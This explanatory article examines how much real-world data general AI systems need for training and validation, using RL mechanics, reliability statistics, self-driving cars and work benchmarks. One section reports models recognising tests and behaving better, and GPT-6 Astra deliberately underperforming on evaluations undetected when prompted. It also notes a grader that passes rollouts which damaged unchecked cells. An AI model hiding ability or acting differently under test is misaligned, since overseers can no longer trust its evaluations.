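# How much real-world data is needed to validate general AI systems

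## The disagreement and the ideas it rests on

In debates about the future of AI, a general AI system is one that could do most of the work people do, including jobs its developers never prepared it for in detail. Forecasters disagree about how much real-world data developers would need to build such a system and to show that it works. Real-world data here means records or results of actual work, markets or physical action. The alternative is synthetic data, which developers can generate in very large amounts using AI or simulations. Transformer, an online publication about AI, stated the question clearly in a July 2026 article, *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Can a model acquire a general ability to learn from limited and mostly synthetic data, with a small number of real examples as a check, or are large volumes of real-world data irreplaceable?

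The question covers both learning and validation. Validation means gathering enough evidence to justify a stated claim about how a system will perform in real use. A system might need little real-world data to learn a job but a good deal more before anyone has grounds to trust it to do that job.

### How a language model learns from scored attempts

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine how likely each possible next token is. Developers first set the weights through pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In *A Stargate for Data*, Will Depue calls the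 internet a one-time subsidy to AI. It gave developers their pretraining text almost free, and later many of the mathematics and coding problems they used for RL. No comparable source of data exists for most office jobs.

In *Spreadsheet-RL*, Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a small open model to edit Excel workbooks. In one example, the model is told to copy a value from the second sheet of a workbook into a blank cell on the first if a certain cell matches on both sheets. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task like this. In this rollout, the model reads the two cells, finds the same street address in each, and looks up the value, 15100. It then runs a few lines of code that write the number into the blank cell, save the file and reopen it to check.

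A grader, which can be a test, a program or another model, then scores the rollout. Here it is a program that opens the saved workbook in Excel, recalculates it and compares the cells named in the task with the same cells in a reference workbook. The rollout scores 1 if they all match and 0 otherwise. The model's reasoning and its final claim to have finished don't affect the score. Because the program checks only the named cells, a rollout that damaged another part of the workbook could still score 1.

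The last step changes the weights. Chi and colleagues use a method called GRPO, which compares several rollouts of the same task. If two of eight rollouts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it. The standard version also divides these differences by the spread of the scores. The update makes the tokens in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely, while a penalty keeps the model from changing too much from its starting point. The cycle then repeats with other tasks.

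If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. The model therefore has to be able to do the tasks occasionally already. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, report that several wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

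The RL environment is the setting in which all this happens. In the example, it consists of Excel, the workbook and the tools the model can use to read and edit cells. A task is one assignment inside the environment, made of an instruction and a way to score the result. Barber and Denain note that people in the field use both "environment" and "task" loosely. A single imitation of Excel might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one.

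Claims about how much of the economy a training set covers are easy to misread when terms like "task" and "environment" are used loosely. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, count tasks, environments and rollouts separately. Under their definitions, a new bug report in a familiar code repository does not add an environment, but a change to the tools or to the form of the grader can. They also count "worlds", such as separate repositories, apps or websites. One of their collections has 128 coding environments drawn from only 11 repositories.

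### Generalisation and sample efficiency

Generalisation means performing well on tasks or in settings unlike those in training. Chi and colleagues trained their model on 5,928 tasks built from posts on an Excel help forum. On SpreadsheetBench, a separate test of 912 problems that also came from online forums, the share the model solved on the first attempt rose from 12.0% to 23.4%. Most of that gain came from better instructions and tools, which had raised the share to 19.3% before reinforcement learning began.

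The researchers then tested the model on professional spreadsheet work, which the forum tasks had not targeted. Success on beginner-level finance tasks rose from 15.6% to 29.3%. In human resources it rose from 0.5% to 3.2%, or from about one task in 185 to six. In real estate the model solved one task in 89 both before and after training. The skill carried over to some professions far better than to others, though results from a model this small are weak evidence of how the largest ones would perform.

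Even the finance result isn't evidence about anyone's actual job, because an AI agent wrote the professional tasks from templates and certification topics. The training set was also partly synthetic. Forum users supplied the problems, but AI coding agents built the reference workbooks that defined a correct answer. Single tasks often mix real-world and synthetic data in this way.

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares Waymo's and Tesla's self-driving systems with a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours. He estimates that the systems needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data, even counting the teenager's sixteen years of prior physical experience as training.

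In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation, suggests that poor sample efficiency and poor generalisation may have a common cause, because both leave AI weak wherever data is scarce.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

Davidson divides data shortages into shortages of quantity, quality and coverage, a scheme he credits to the AI researcher Herbie Bradley. Data quantity is how much a developer has of the kinds of data it already holds. More Wikipedia text or more coding environments of the same difficulty would increase it. Data quality is how well the data demonstrates a skill it already contains, so expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems would raise it. Data coverage is whether the dataset contains the skill at all. For example, a developer might have thousands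 of finished financial models in Excel but no record of a person building one, so the dataset would cover the finished product but not the work of making it.

Coverage is the main issue here because of the order in which many forecasters expect things to happen. Davidson divides the future into three rough phases:

1. Developers keep scaling up current methods until AI matches people at AI research.
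2. AI improves AI software very quickly inside data centres, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion.
3. AI spreads to thousands of particular jobs.

During the second phase, developers would train systems on code, mathematics, long projects and general computer use because these data are valuable for AI research. The resulting systems could be superb at research and still have almost no data on how a warehouse handles returns or how a valuer prices an office block. More or better code would not fill that gap.

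Depue is far more worried about data than Davidson is, but he identifies the same shortage. In *A Stargate for Data* he calls coverage the "binding constraint" on automating the economy, and he distinguishes it from the volume of data in areas that developers already train on. He says the missing data is every workflow and edge case that sits in a private store or in someone's head. The two sides therefore mostly agree about which data is missing, but they disagree about whether a system would need a vast set of expert-made examples for each job or roughly what a new employee sees.

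### Who holds which view

On the broad-data view, general AI needs large amounts of real-world data from most kinds of work. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the fullest case for this view in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that for most tasks the data it would practise on does not yet exist. He thinks only deployment across the economy will produce that data.

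Bradley, whom Reed credits with an earlier version of the argument, warns against assuming that a system can improve inside an AI company with no outside help. Patel's reasons have more to do with how current training works. RL can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows occasionally, so Patel concludes that developers also need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" (records of experts doing the work) in every field.

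Patel also treats the companies' purchases as evidence that their models do not learn as people do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he points out that developers pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People do not rehearse every program they might need, and a model that learned as they do would not have to either. The inference is reasonable but not decisive. Patel himself raises the main alternative explanation, that teaching a common skill once during training may be cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it on the job.

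Finding a much better learning algorithm would answer most of Patel's objection but not Reed's. Patel thinks a learner as good as a human would largely solve robotics, but he doubts that AI researchers that lack this ability could invent it soon. Reed thinks even an enormous gain in sample efficiency doesn't help when there is no relevant data.

On the small-data view, a sufficiently good learner needs little real-world data to learn or to be validated. Davidson is the main advocate of this view in this debate, and David Rein, lead author of the GPQA science benchmark, agrees. Davidson's argument depends on distinguishing a trained model, whose weights are fixed, from the learning algorithm that produced it. A model trained on chess plays Go badly, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero, a game-playing system, mastered both games. Davidson expects automated researchers to find an algorithm that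 needs no more examples of a job than a person does, and to check it on a modest number of real tasks.

Davidson still thinks data shortages could significantly delay the first phase, the automation of AI research, if RL continues to generalise poorly. Developers might then have to build data for most parts of a researcher's work.

A third proposal is that AI will need real-world data, but people or robots could gather it quickly. Davidson imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months, which would produce roughly 300 years of experience per job. He adds that skills specific to one role would take longer, because the AI would have to shadow the one person who does it. He considers companies' willingness to share their data the larger uncertainty.

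Reed accepts that an AI company might build factories and put cameras and motion sensors on the workers, and he lists robotics among the ways AI could tackle problems that do not come as text. But he doubts this would happen quickly. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, developers would need months of recordings to begin, and the first round would fail.

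### Why forecasters care

The dispute matters most to people who expect AI to automate its own research. If each generation of AI can build a better successor, progress inside the data centre could become very fast. Whether the rest of the economy changes within months or over many years depends heavily on how much data AI needs to take on each new job. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the software intelligence explosion. Transformer gives the other side's range as perhaps five years, twenty, or longer.

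Some delays would remain on either view. For example, testing whether a drug slows ageing may take decades, no matter how quickly the AI that designed it learned medicine. But a long wait for data does not imply a long wait for any economic effect. Depue expects pretraining and RL, with modest improvements, to automate most knowledge work without a breakthrough in learning, at a pace set by how quickly developers can collect the data.

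The two timetables require different preparations. Under the faster one, governments and workers would have little time to respond once AI research was automated, and events inside a few companies would deserve most of the attention. Reed thinks the current policy focus on those companies' internal use of AI may be misplaced. If AI systems have to be deployed to become more capable, outsiders would see much of the progress as it happened, and the businesses and governments that hold records of real economic activity would have far more bargaining power than they now realise.

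## What it means to validate a general AI system

Davidson would check a learning algorithm on a modest number of real tasks, while his critics expect developers to need evidence from across the economy. Part of the disagreement comes from the two sides having different claims in mind. "The system works" can mean any of the following:

- This trained model does these particular jobs well.
- This trained model will do well at jobs on which nobody has tested it.
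- This learning algorithm will pick up new jobs quickly.

To support the claim about tested jobs, a developer gives the model many tasks from each job and counts the failures. For the claim about untested jobs, the number of tasks matters less than the number of different jobs and how the developer chose them. Testing a model on ten thousand more tax returns provides almost no evidence of how it would draw up a nursing rota. To test the claim about learning, the developer picks a job that is new to the algorithm, gives the algorithm a fixed amount of experience, and measures the resulting model's skill. That measurement may take hundreds of tasks, but the trial provides only one observation of whether the algorithm can learn a job.

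According to Transformer, Davidson argues that an AI that could quickly learn to practise law, play Pokémon and predict drug discoveries would probably have a general way of learning. The sceptics' main counterexample, the self-driving car, is mostly about whether a finished system does one job safely. Both sides could be right, since an algorithm could pass Davidson's check and a hospital could still want to see how the model it produced handles prescriptions.

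The claims support each other to a degree. Hospitals trust a new doctor partly because they trust the medical school, and a long run of good models from one algorithm would likewise be evidence about the next model it produces. An algorithm that nobody has invented yet has no such record.

### What an employer knows about a new hire

Hiring is the best everyday precedent for the small-data view. A firm that hires an accountant has usually seen a CV, some references, an interview and perhaps a two-hour exercise. That is far too little evidence to show that she will make a serious error in fewer than 1% of month-end accounts, but the firm hires her anyway because it expects her to learn the job.

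The small sample works partly because employers already know a lot about people from long experience with other employees. Someone who can explain a difficult reconciliation can nearly always remember yesterday's meeting, and would query a $4 million invoice from a stationery supplier. In an AI system, one skill is a less reliable sign of another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that GPT-4's reported top 10% score on the bar exam gives little idea of whether it could practise law.

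After someone is hired, a manager checks their first month's work, and a probation period limits the damage if the firm chose badly. The employer thus collects a large sample of real work while already benefiting from it. An AI system could go through the same process, but if its weights were fixed, it would be no more skilled at the end of probation than at the start, apart from the help of any notes it had kept.

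A system that learned on the job would raise a different difficulty. By the end of the year it would differ somewhat from the system that passed the test, and somebody would have to decide how much of the old evidence still applied. Employers face the same question with human accountants, but their mistakes vary from person to person. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so the same flaw could appear in every firm in the same week. An advantage of copying is that firms could pool their records, and one firm's check would count for every copy that had not since learned something different.

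### How many clean tasks support a given reliability

Suppose a model fails a fraction p of the tasks in some job, and its failures are independent. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a test of n tasks produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, the model would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

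Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this bound is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a certain complication can rule out a rate above about 5%, but not a lower one.

By the same rule, 300 tasks without an error support a claim of 99% reliability, and 3,000 support 99.9%. Each additional nine requires ten times as many tasks. Even 99% is a modest standard for some work. An office worker who completed 20 tasks a day at that rate would get about one wrong each week, and a project with 100 steps, each 99% reliable, would finish without an error about 37% of the time.

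Three hundred tasks is also the minimum, because it is enough only if the model never fails. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 475 tasks to support the same claim. Two failures would raise the number to about 630. Even a model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure.

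Outsiders can do this arithmetic only if the developer publishes the number of tasks. A 99% score could come from one failure in 100 tasks, which leaves open a true failure rate of nearly 5%, or from 100 failures in 10,000, which rules out a rate above about 1.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (the safety report that accompanies the model) omitted the number of test items in an internal benchmark of hallucinations, or made-up facts. Without that number, outsiders can't work out which hallucination rates the score rules out.

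The rule also assumes that the test tasks are a random draw from the work that the claim covers. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a case where this assumption failed. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, but a warning is useful only before then. More test cases of the same kind would have made the developers more confident without revealing the problem.

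Graders that miss some kinds of failure, like the Excel grader described earlier, can mislead in a similar way. If a grader catches only half of all failures, 300 tasks with no detected failures support an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate, twice the bound they would support with a perfect grader.

### One sample of all work, or one for each occupation

The small-data and broad-data views imply very different amounts of testing, and estimating those amounts requires a count of jobs. The US occupational database O*NET currently lists 1,016 occupational titles and gathers detailed data on 923 of them. According to O*NET's *What's New?*, the August 2026 release has data from workers or occupational experts for 912. Nine hundred is therefore a fair round figure for the number of jobs.

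Validating 900 occupations separately at 99% takes 900 × 300, or 270,000, tasks without a failure. A single random sample of all work takes only 300, but it supports a much weaker claim, that the model succeeds on 99% of tasks averaged over the whole economy. Three hundred tasks would leave at least 623 of the 923 occupations untested. The model could fail every task in nine occupations of average size and still meet the standard. If the sample reflected how often people do each kind of task, it would also include a lot of office administration and probably no air traffic control.

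Even 270,000 tasks would leave some doubt about individual occupations. A model that failed exactly 1% of the time in every occupation would still pass about 44 of the 900 tests by luck. To be 95% confident that all 900 occupations met the standard at once, a developer would need about 975 tasks in each without a failure, or nearly 880,000 in total. Occupations are also broad categories. O*NET links more than 19,000 task statements to them, and running 300 tests for each statement would take 5.7 million tests.

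One compromise, which neither side discusses much, is to test a random sample of occupations. If a developer draws 59 at random and the model completes 300 tasks without error in each, 17,700 in all, the developer can be 95% confident that the model's success rate is below 99% in no more than about 5% of occupations. This is direct evidence about untested occupations, and it takes roughly a fifteenth as many tasks as testing every occupation. But the model could still fall short in up to about 46 occupations, and nobody would know which.

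The draw has to be random, but developers test where tasks are easy to obtain and grade, and those tend to be the jobs they trained on. Fifty-nine successes in software, finance and customer support would justify a claim about similar jobs, but would not reduce the uncertainty about how the system handles warehouse returns.

The same calculation applies to learning. If an algorithm learned 30 randomly chosen jobs to the required standard, the upper bound on the share of jobs it could not learn would be about 10%. A small number of jobs can therefore support a useful claim about a learning algorithm. But this takes more than "a few real tasks", because each job needs enough tasks to establish that the algorithm learned it. Developers might also use those results to choose among algorithms, which raises a separate problem.

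### Why tasks from one domain are not independent

A model that misunderstands how a payroll program handles part-time staff will fail on most tasks involving part-time staff. Once a tester has seen it fail two of them, a third failure adds little information. The same is true of successes. This matters for AI testing because developers often make many tasks from a few sources, as with He and colleagues' coding environments.

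Statisticians handle this with an effective sample size, which is the number of independent tasks that would carry the same information. With n tasks in total, m tasks in each domain and a correlation of ρ between the results of two tasks in the same domain, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

When ρ is 0, every task counts in full, and when ρ is 1, each domain counts as one observation however many tasks it contains. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) also describes the second limit. With 30 domains of 100 tasks each and ρ = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the 3,000 tasks count as about 98 independent ones. If the system completed all 3,000 without a failure, the developer could claim about 97% reliability, rather than the 99.9% that 3,000 independent tasks would support.

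More tasks from the same 30 domains would hardly help. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches 30/0.3, or 100, and never passes it. Spreading the same 3,000 tasks over more domains makes a much larger difference:

| Domains | Tasks in each | Effective sample size | Approximate upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 98 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 30 | 309 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 10 | 811 | 0.4% |
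| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

This correction applies to claims that extend beyond the tested domains. A developer who claims only that the model works in those 30 domains can ignore how they differ from the rest of the economy. Clustering within a domain can still reduce the effective sample size, for instance when 100 payroll tasks all come from one company or one template. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes this point about safety tests, whose prompts often come from a modest number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between prompts from the same template, the effective sample size is about 71% smaller than the number of prompts.

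The same paper gives an example from Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal in Anthropic's comparison. If each prompt counts as one observation, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%, which is informative. But the model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and on one of the four prompts about half of the sampled responses failed. Anthropic did not report how many responses failed overall, so nobody can calculate the failure rate per response, which is the rate users would experience.

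ρ is hard to estimate. The value of 0.3 above is only an illustration, and a test with no failures gives no way to estimate ρ because there are no failures to compare. The usual error bars don't help either. They rely on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples, and they shrink to zero width when every task succeeds. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tried several methods on simulated tests with clustered questions and a known true value. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

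The two sides of the data debate should expect different values of ρ. On the broad-data view, a model with no data on how warehouses handle returns will probably fail most tasks about returns, so its failures will cluster and ρ will be high. If a model could fill such gaps from a few examples, its failures would mostly be scattered and ρ would be low. Developers could measure this now by publishing results for each domain alongside the average.

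### What self-driving cars show about validation

Driving is the clearest case of AI validation in the physical world, because failures are usually visible and governments have counted human crashes for decades. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, applied to miles instead of tasks, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher.

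A hundred self-driving cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to drive 275 million miles, the death-free distance needed to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. In 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a public release. Less severe outcomes require fewer miles: about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough for comparison with the human rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles. Measuring precisely how much safer the cars are than human drivers takes far more driving, hundreds of billions of miles in some of their calculations.

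This calculation doesn't depend on how the car learned to drive. A system that learned in 20 hours, as a teenager can, would still need the same 275 million miles if failure-free driving were the only evidence of its safety. Better sample efficiency therefore shortens validation only if people have other reasons to trust what the system learned.

Waymo has since driven nearly that far. Its September 2026 analysis covers more than 270 million fully autonomous miles in five metropolitan areas through June. Compared with human drivers, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse. The company estimates 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars were in about 185 and human drivers would have been in about 1,025, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

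There is much less evidence on deaths. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of RAND's threshold. Analysts also caution that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The findings therefore support a strong claim about injuries on such roads and a weaker one about driving in general.

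Waymo's mileage also combines the records of several different systems, because the company has changed its software, vehicles and cities. Lorenzo Strigini, in a mailing-list exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Early miles are evidence about the present system only to the extent that the changes did no harm. Strigini adds that the long wait to accumulate enough miles applies when accident-free driving is the only evidence. Engineers can also use simulations, near misses and tests of individual parts, each of which can reduce the mileage they need.

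That is roughly how Waymo put cars on the road before it had enough miles of crash data. Waymo calls that data "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness separately, before deployment. It then expands in stages. In July 2026 Waymo said that driverless rides in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver would begin with its own employees, while human specialists were still riding in a new vehicle model to validate it. Waymo clearly builds on its earlier work when it enters a new city, but it doesn't treat success in Phoenix as enough to validate the same task in Denver.

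Some failures appear only when a system is in use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes how Waymo cars once crowded into a parking lot reserved for idling and honked at one another in the middle of the night. Each car might have passed any test of its own driving, because the problem came from the way the cars interacted. A firm that used a thousand copies of one AI worker could have the same kind of problem.

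### How far the lesson carries over to office work

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to argue that automation will be slow. Developers improved the cars through a loop in which better software could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. AlphaZero improved through a similar loop in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars needed more than two decades because safety limited how much bigger each round of driving could be than the one before. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they expect many other applications to need such loops, sector by sector and sometimes company by company, because much working knowledge is unwritten and firms may not want to share their data.

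The comparison with self-driving cars shows that a general learning method doesn't guarantee quick progress where errors do serious harm and simulation is poor. It's a weaker guide to how long validation takes, because the two decades include time developers spent on sensors, on regulation and on getting much less capable AI to recognise a pedestrian at all. The cars also needed far more data to learn than a person does, and a better learner might not need so much.

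Most office errors are also less harmful than a crash. A colleague can reject a bad draft before anyone relies on it, and a company can restore yesterday's version of a spreadsheet. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that booking travel or answering customers is far less consequential than driving, though they think errors there are still serious enough to make learning from real experience difficult. The reliability required differs even more. Completing three hundred tasks without an error supports a claim of 99% reliability, which may be enough for first drafts that someone will read, whereas the driving standard is about one death in 92 million miles.

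At the lower standard, the volume of testing isn't a serious obstacle. If an expert took an hour to check each task and charged $100, checking the 270,000 tasks for all 900 occupations would cost $27 million. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has reached billions of dollars a year. Testing at 99.99% would require 27 million tasks and cost $2.7 billion. The largest companies could still afford that, but the sample would no longer be small.

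These calculations leave out tasks that take months to judge. A crash is obvious immediately, but a poor hiring decision or a badly drafted contract may look fine for years. Office work also includes errors as serious as many crashes, such as approving the wrong drug dose or wiring a client's savings to the wrong account, and an average over the whole job hides them. After 300 tasks without an error, a sensible employer would let an AI prepare payments but have a person approve them. This would also build up the longer record the AI needs before it can work alone.

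### When the model recognises the test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is getting harder to defend. A model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this may lead it to behave better than it otherwise would. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the highlights in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz expects future Astra models always to be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course. That prediction goes further than the finding, but an increase in evaluation awareness is a problem for anyone relying on test results.

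If a model acts differently when it detects a test, then completing 300 test tasks without a failure puts a bound on how often it fails in tests, but not on how often it fails in real use. Running 30,000 tasks wouldn't fix this, because the extra tasks would have the same flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings."

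A model's ability to detect tests most undermines claims about its conduct, because it can avoid cutting corners when it detects signs of a test. Detecting a test can't give it the ability to value an office block, though it might take more care than usual. It can also hide ability. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, though this doesn't show that it would do so unprompted.

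Tests that resemble ordinary work more closely should reduce the problem. OpenAI ran one simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Records of the model's work for real users would be better still. Developers would therefore have reason to collect real-world data for validation even if they no longer needed it for training.

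## Tests drawn from real work and what they predict

None of the best-known tests of AI at work uses a random sample of jobs from the whole economy, but three come closer than most. They are GDPval, built by OpenAI; the Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI; and APEX-Agents, built by Mercor, which hires professionals to produce data for AI developers. All three consist of assignments that take a professional hours or days.

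### Three attempts to sample work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used national statistics to choose the 44 occupations in *GDPval*, which range from film editors to real estate brokers. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote at least 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on their own work. In one task, a service representative at a government agency has to answer an email about a retirement savings plan. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

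To grade a task, an expert in the occupation compares the AI's work with another professional's, without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the first models tested, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), Epoch AI's review of all three tests.

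The score does not mean the model failed 26% of the tasks. Work that loses the comparison may still be usable, and work that wins may contain a serious error, so the score can't be converted into a failure rate. Even if the experts had graded each attempt pass or fail, 30 tasks without a failure would support a claim of only about 90% reliability in that occupation.

To build the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished jobs instead of commissioning new tasks. They hired freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid them an average of $41 for an old project, including the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. With some projects from elsewhere, the index contains 240 projects, which average 29 hours of work. Many involve design, video, audio or 3D models. Three people judge each AI attempt and decide by majority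 whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's work.

At first, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, or about 38 projects. Some of the rise may come from more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham report that the original agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision.

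*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) is narrower but has more of the clutter of an office. Teams of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers acted out 33 client projects over five to ten days each. The projects left behind an average of 166 files each, and the professionals then wrote 480 tasks that require an AI to find and use the right ones. A language model grades the AI's answer against a checklist, and the AI passes only if its answer meets every item. Gemini 3 Flash initially had the highest score, 24.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the record to 30% by February 2026.

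| Test | Range of work | Size | Average human time | First top score | Later top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 44 occupations | 1,320 tasks | 7 hours | 47.6% (October 2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 23 freelance categories | 240 projects | 29 hours | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 3 jobs | 480 tasks | 1.8 hours | 24.0% (January 2026) | 30% (February 2026) |

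Developers have released much stronger models since February, so the GDPval and APEX-Agents figures probably understate what AI can do now. But newer results are often hard to compare with older ones. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, ran GPT-6 Astra on GDPval tasks in September, but Brand and Burnham note that the firm's version of the test uses an AI judge to compare models with each other, not with people. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) warns that its APEX-Agents scores aren't comparable with those on the public leaderboard, which uses newer tools and the maximum amount of reasoning.

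### How much of the economy the tests cover

GDPval covers 44 of the 831 occupations that Patwardhan and colleagues chose from, or about 5%. People in those 44 occupations earn $3 trillion a year, a little under 30% of the roughly $10.5 trillion that American employees earn in total. Their share of working hours is probably lower, since well-paid office jobs are overrepresented.

The tasks also represent only part of each job. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers, who spent 47% of their working time on the core activities of the job. They spent the rest on meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time. If the same were true of GDPval's occupations, the test would represent about 14% of the economy's paid time. This is a rough estimate, because a nurse's or a shop supervisor's day is very different from a lawyer's.

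The three jobs in APEX-Agents are 0.3% of the 923 occupations on which O*NET gathers detailed data. The broader occupations they belong to employ perhaps 1% of American workers, and the test includes only their core activities. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, or 36%, but these don't correspond to occupations, so they can't be converted directly into a share of working time. Together, the three tests contain about 17,000 hours of human work, or roughly eight and a half years for one full-time employee.

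The omissions are similar in all three:

- *Physical work.* GDPval has no manual tasks, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs such as local photography.
- *Long projects.* Some of the freelance projects took more than 100 hours, but half took less than 12. Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that nobody can judge straight away, such as improving a website's position in search results.
- *Tacit company knowledge.* Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, private personal data or a firm's own software.
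- *Dealings with other people.* The tests have no tutoring, negotiation or project management. The AI receives one written brief and can't ask the client what it means. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from GDPval tasks, performance fell.

These gaps make the scores less useful for settling the data dispute. Work that leaves no tidy record is hard to put in a test for the same reason it's hard to train on, so the tests leave out much of the work that AI should do badly if the broad-data view is right. But omissions can also make AI look worse. Mazeika and colleagues also dropped back-end programming because their graders couldn't easily inspect it in a web browser, and programming is one of the things AI does best.

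### Whether a passing solution is a usable one

The clearest evidence on what these tests predict comes from software. According to Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. The model receives the code and the bug report, and an automatic grader runs a set of tests on its solution. In a real project, the solution would also have to satisfy the maintainers, who decide which proposed changes (pull requests) to merge into the main code.

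For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, of which 265 had passed the automatic grader. The pull requests came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before. They didn't know who or what had written any of the code.

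The maintainers approved only 68% of the human fixes. Reviewers evidently differ in their standards, or change them, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers' approval averaged about 24 percentage points below the automatic score (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points without it. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged.

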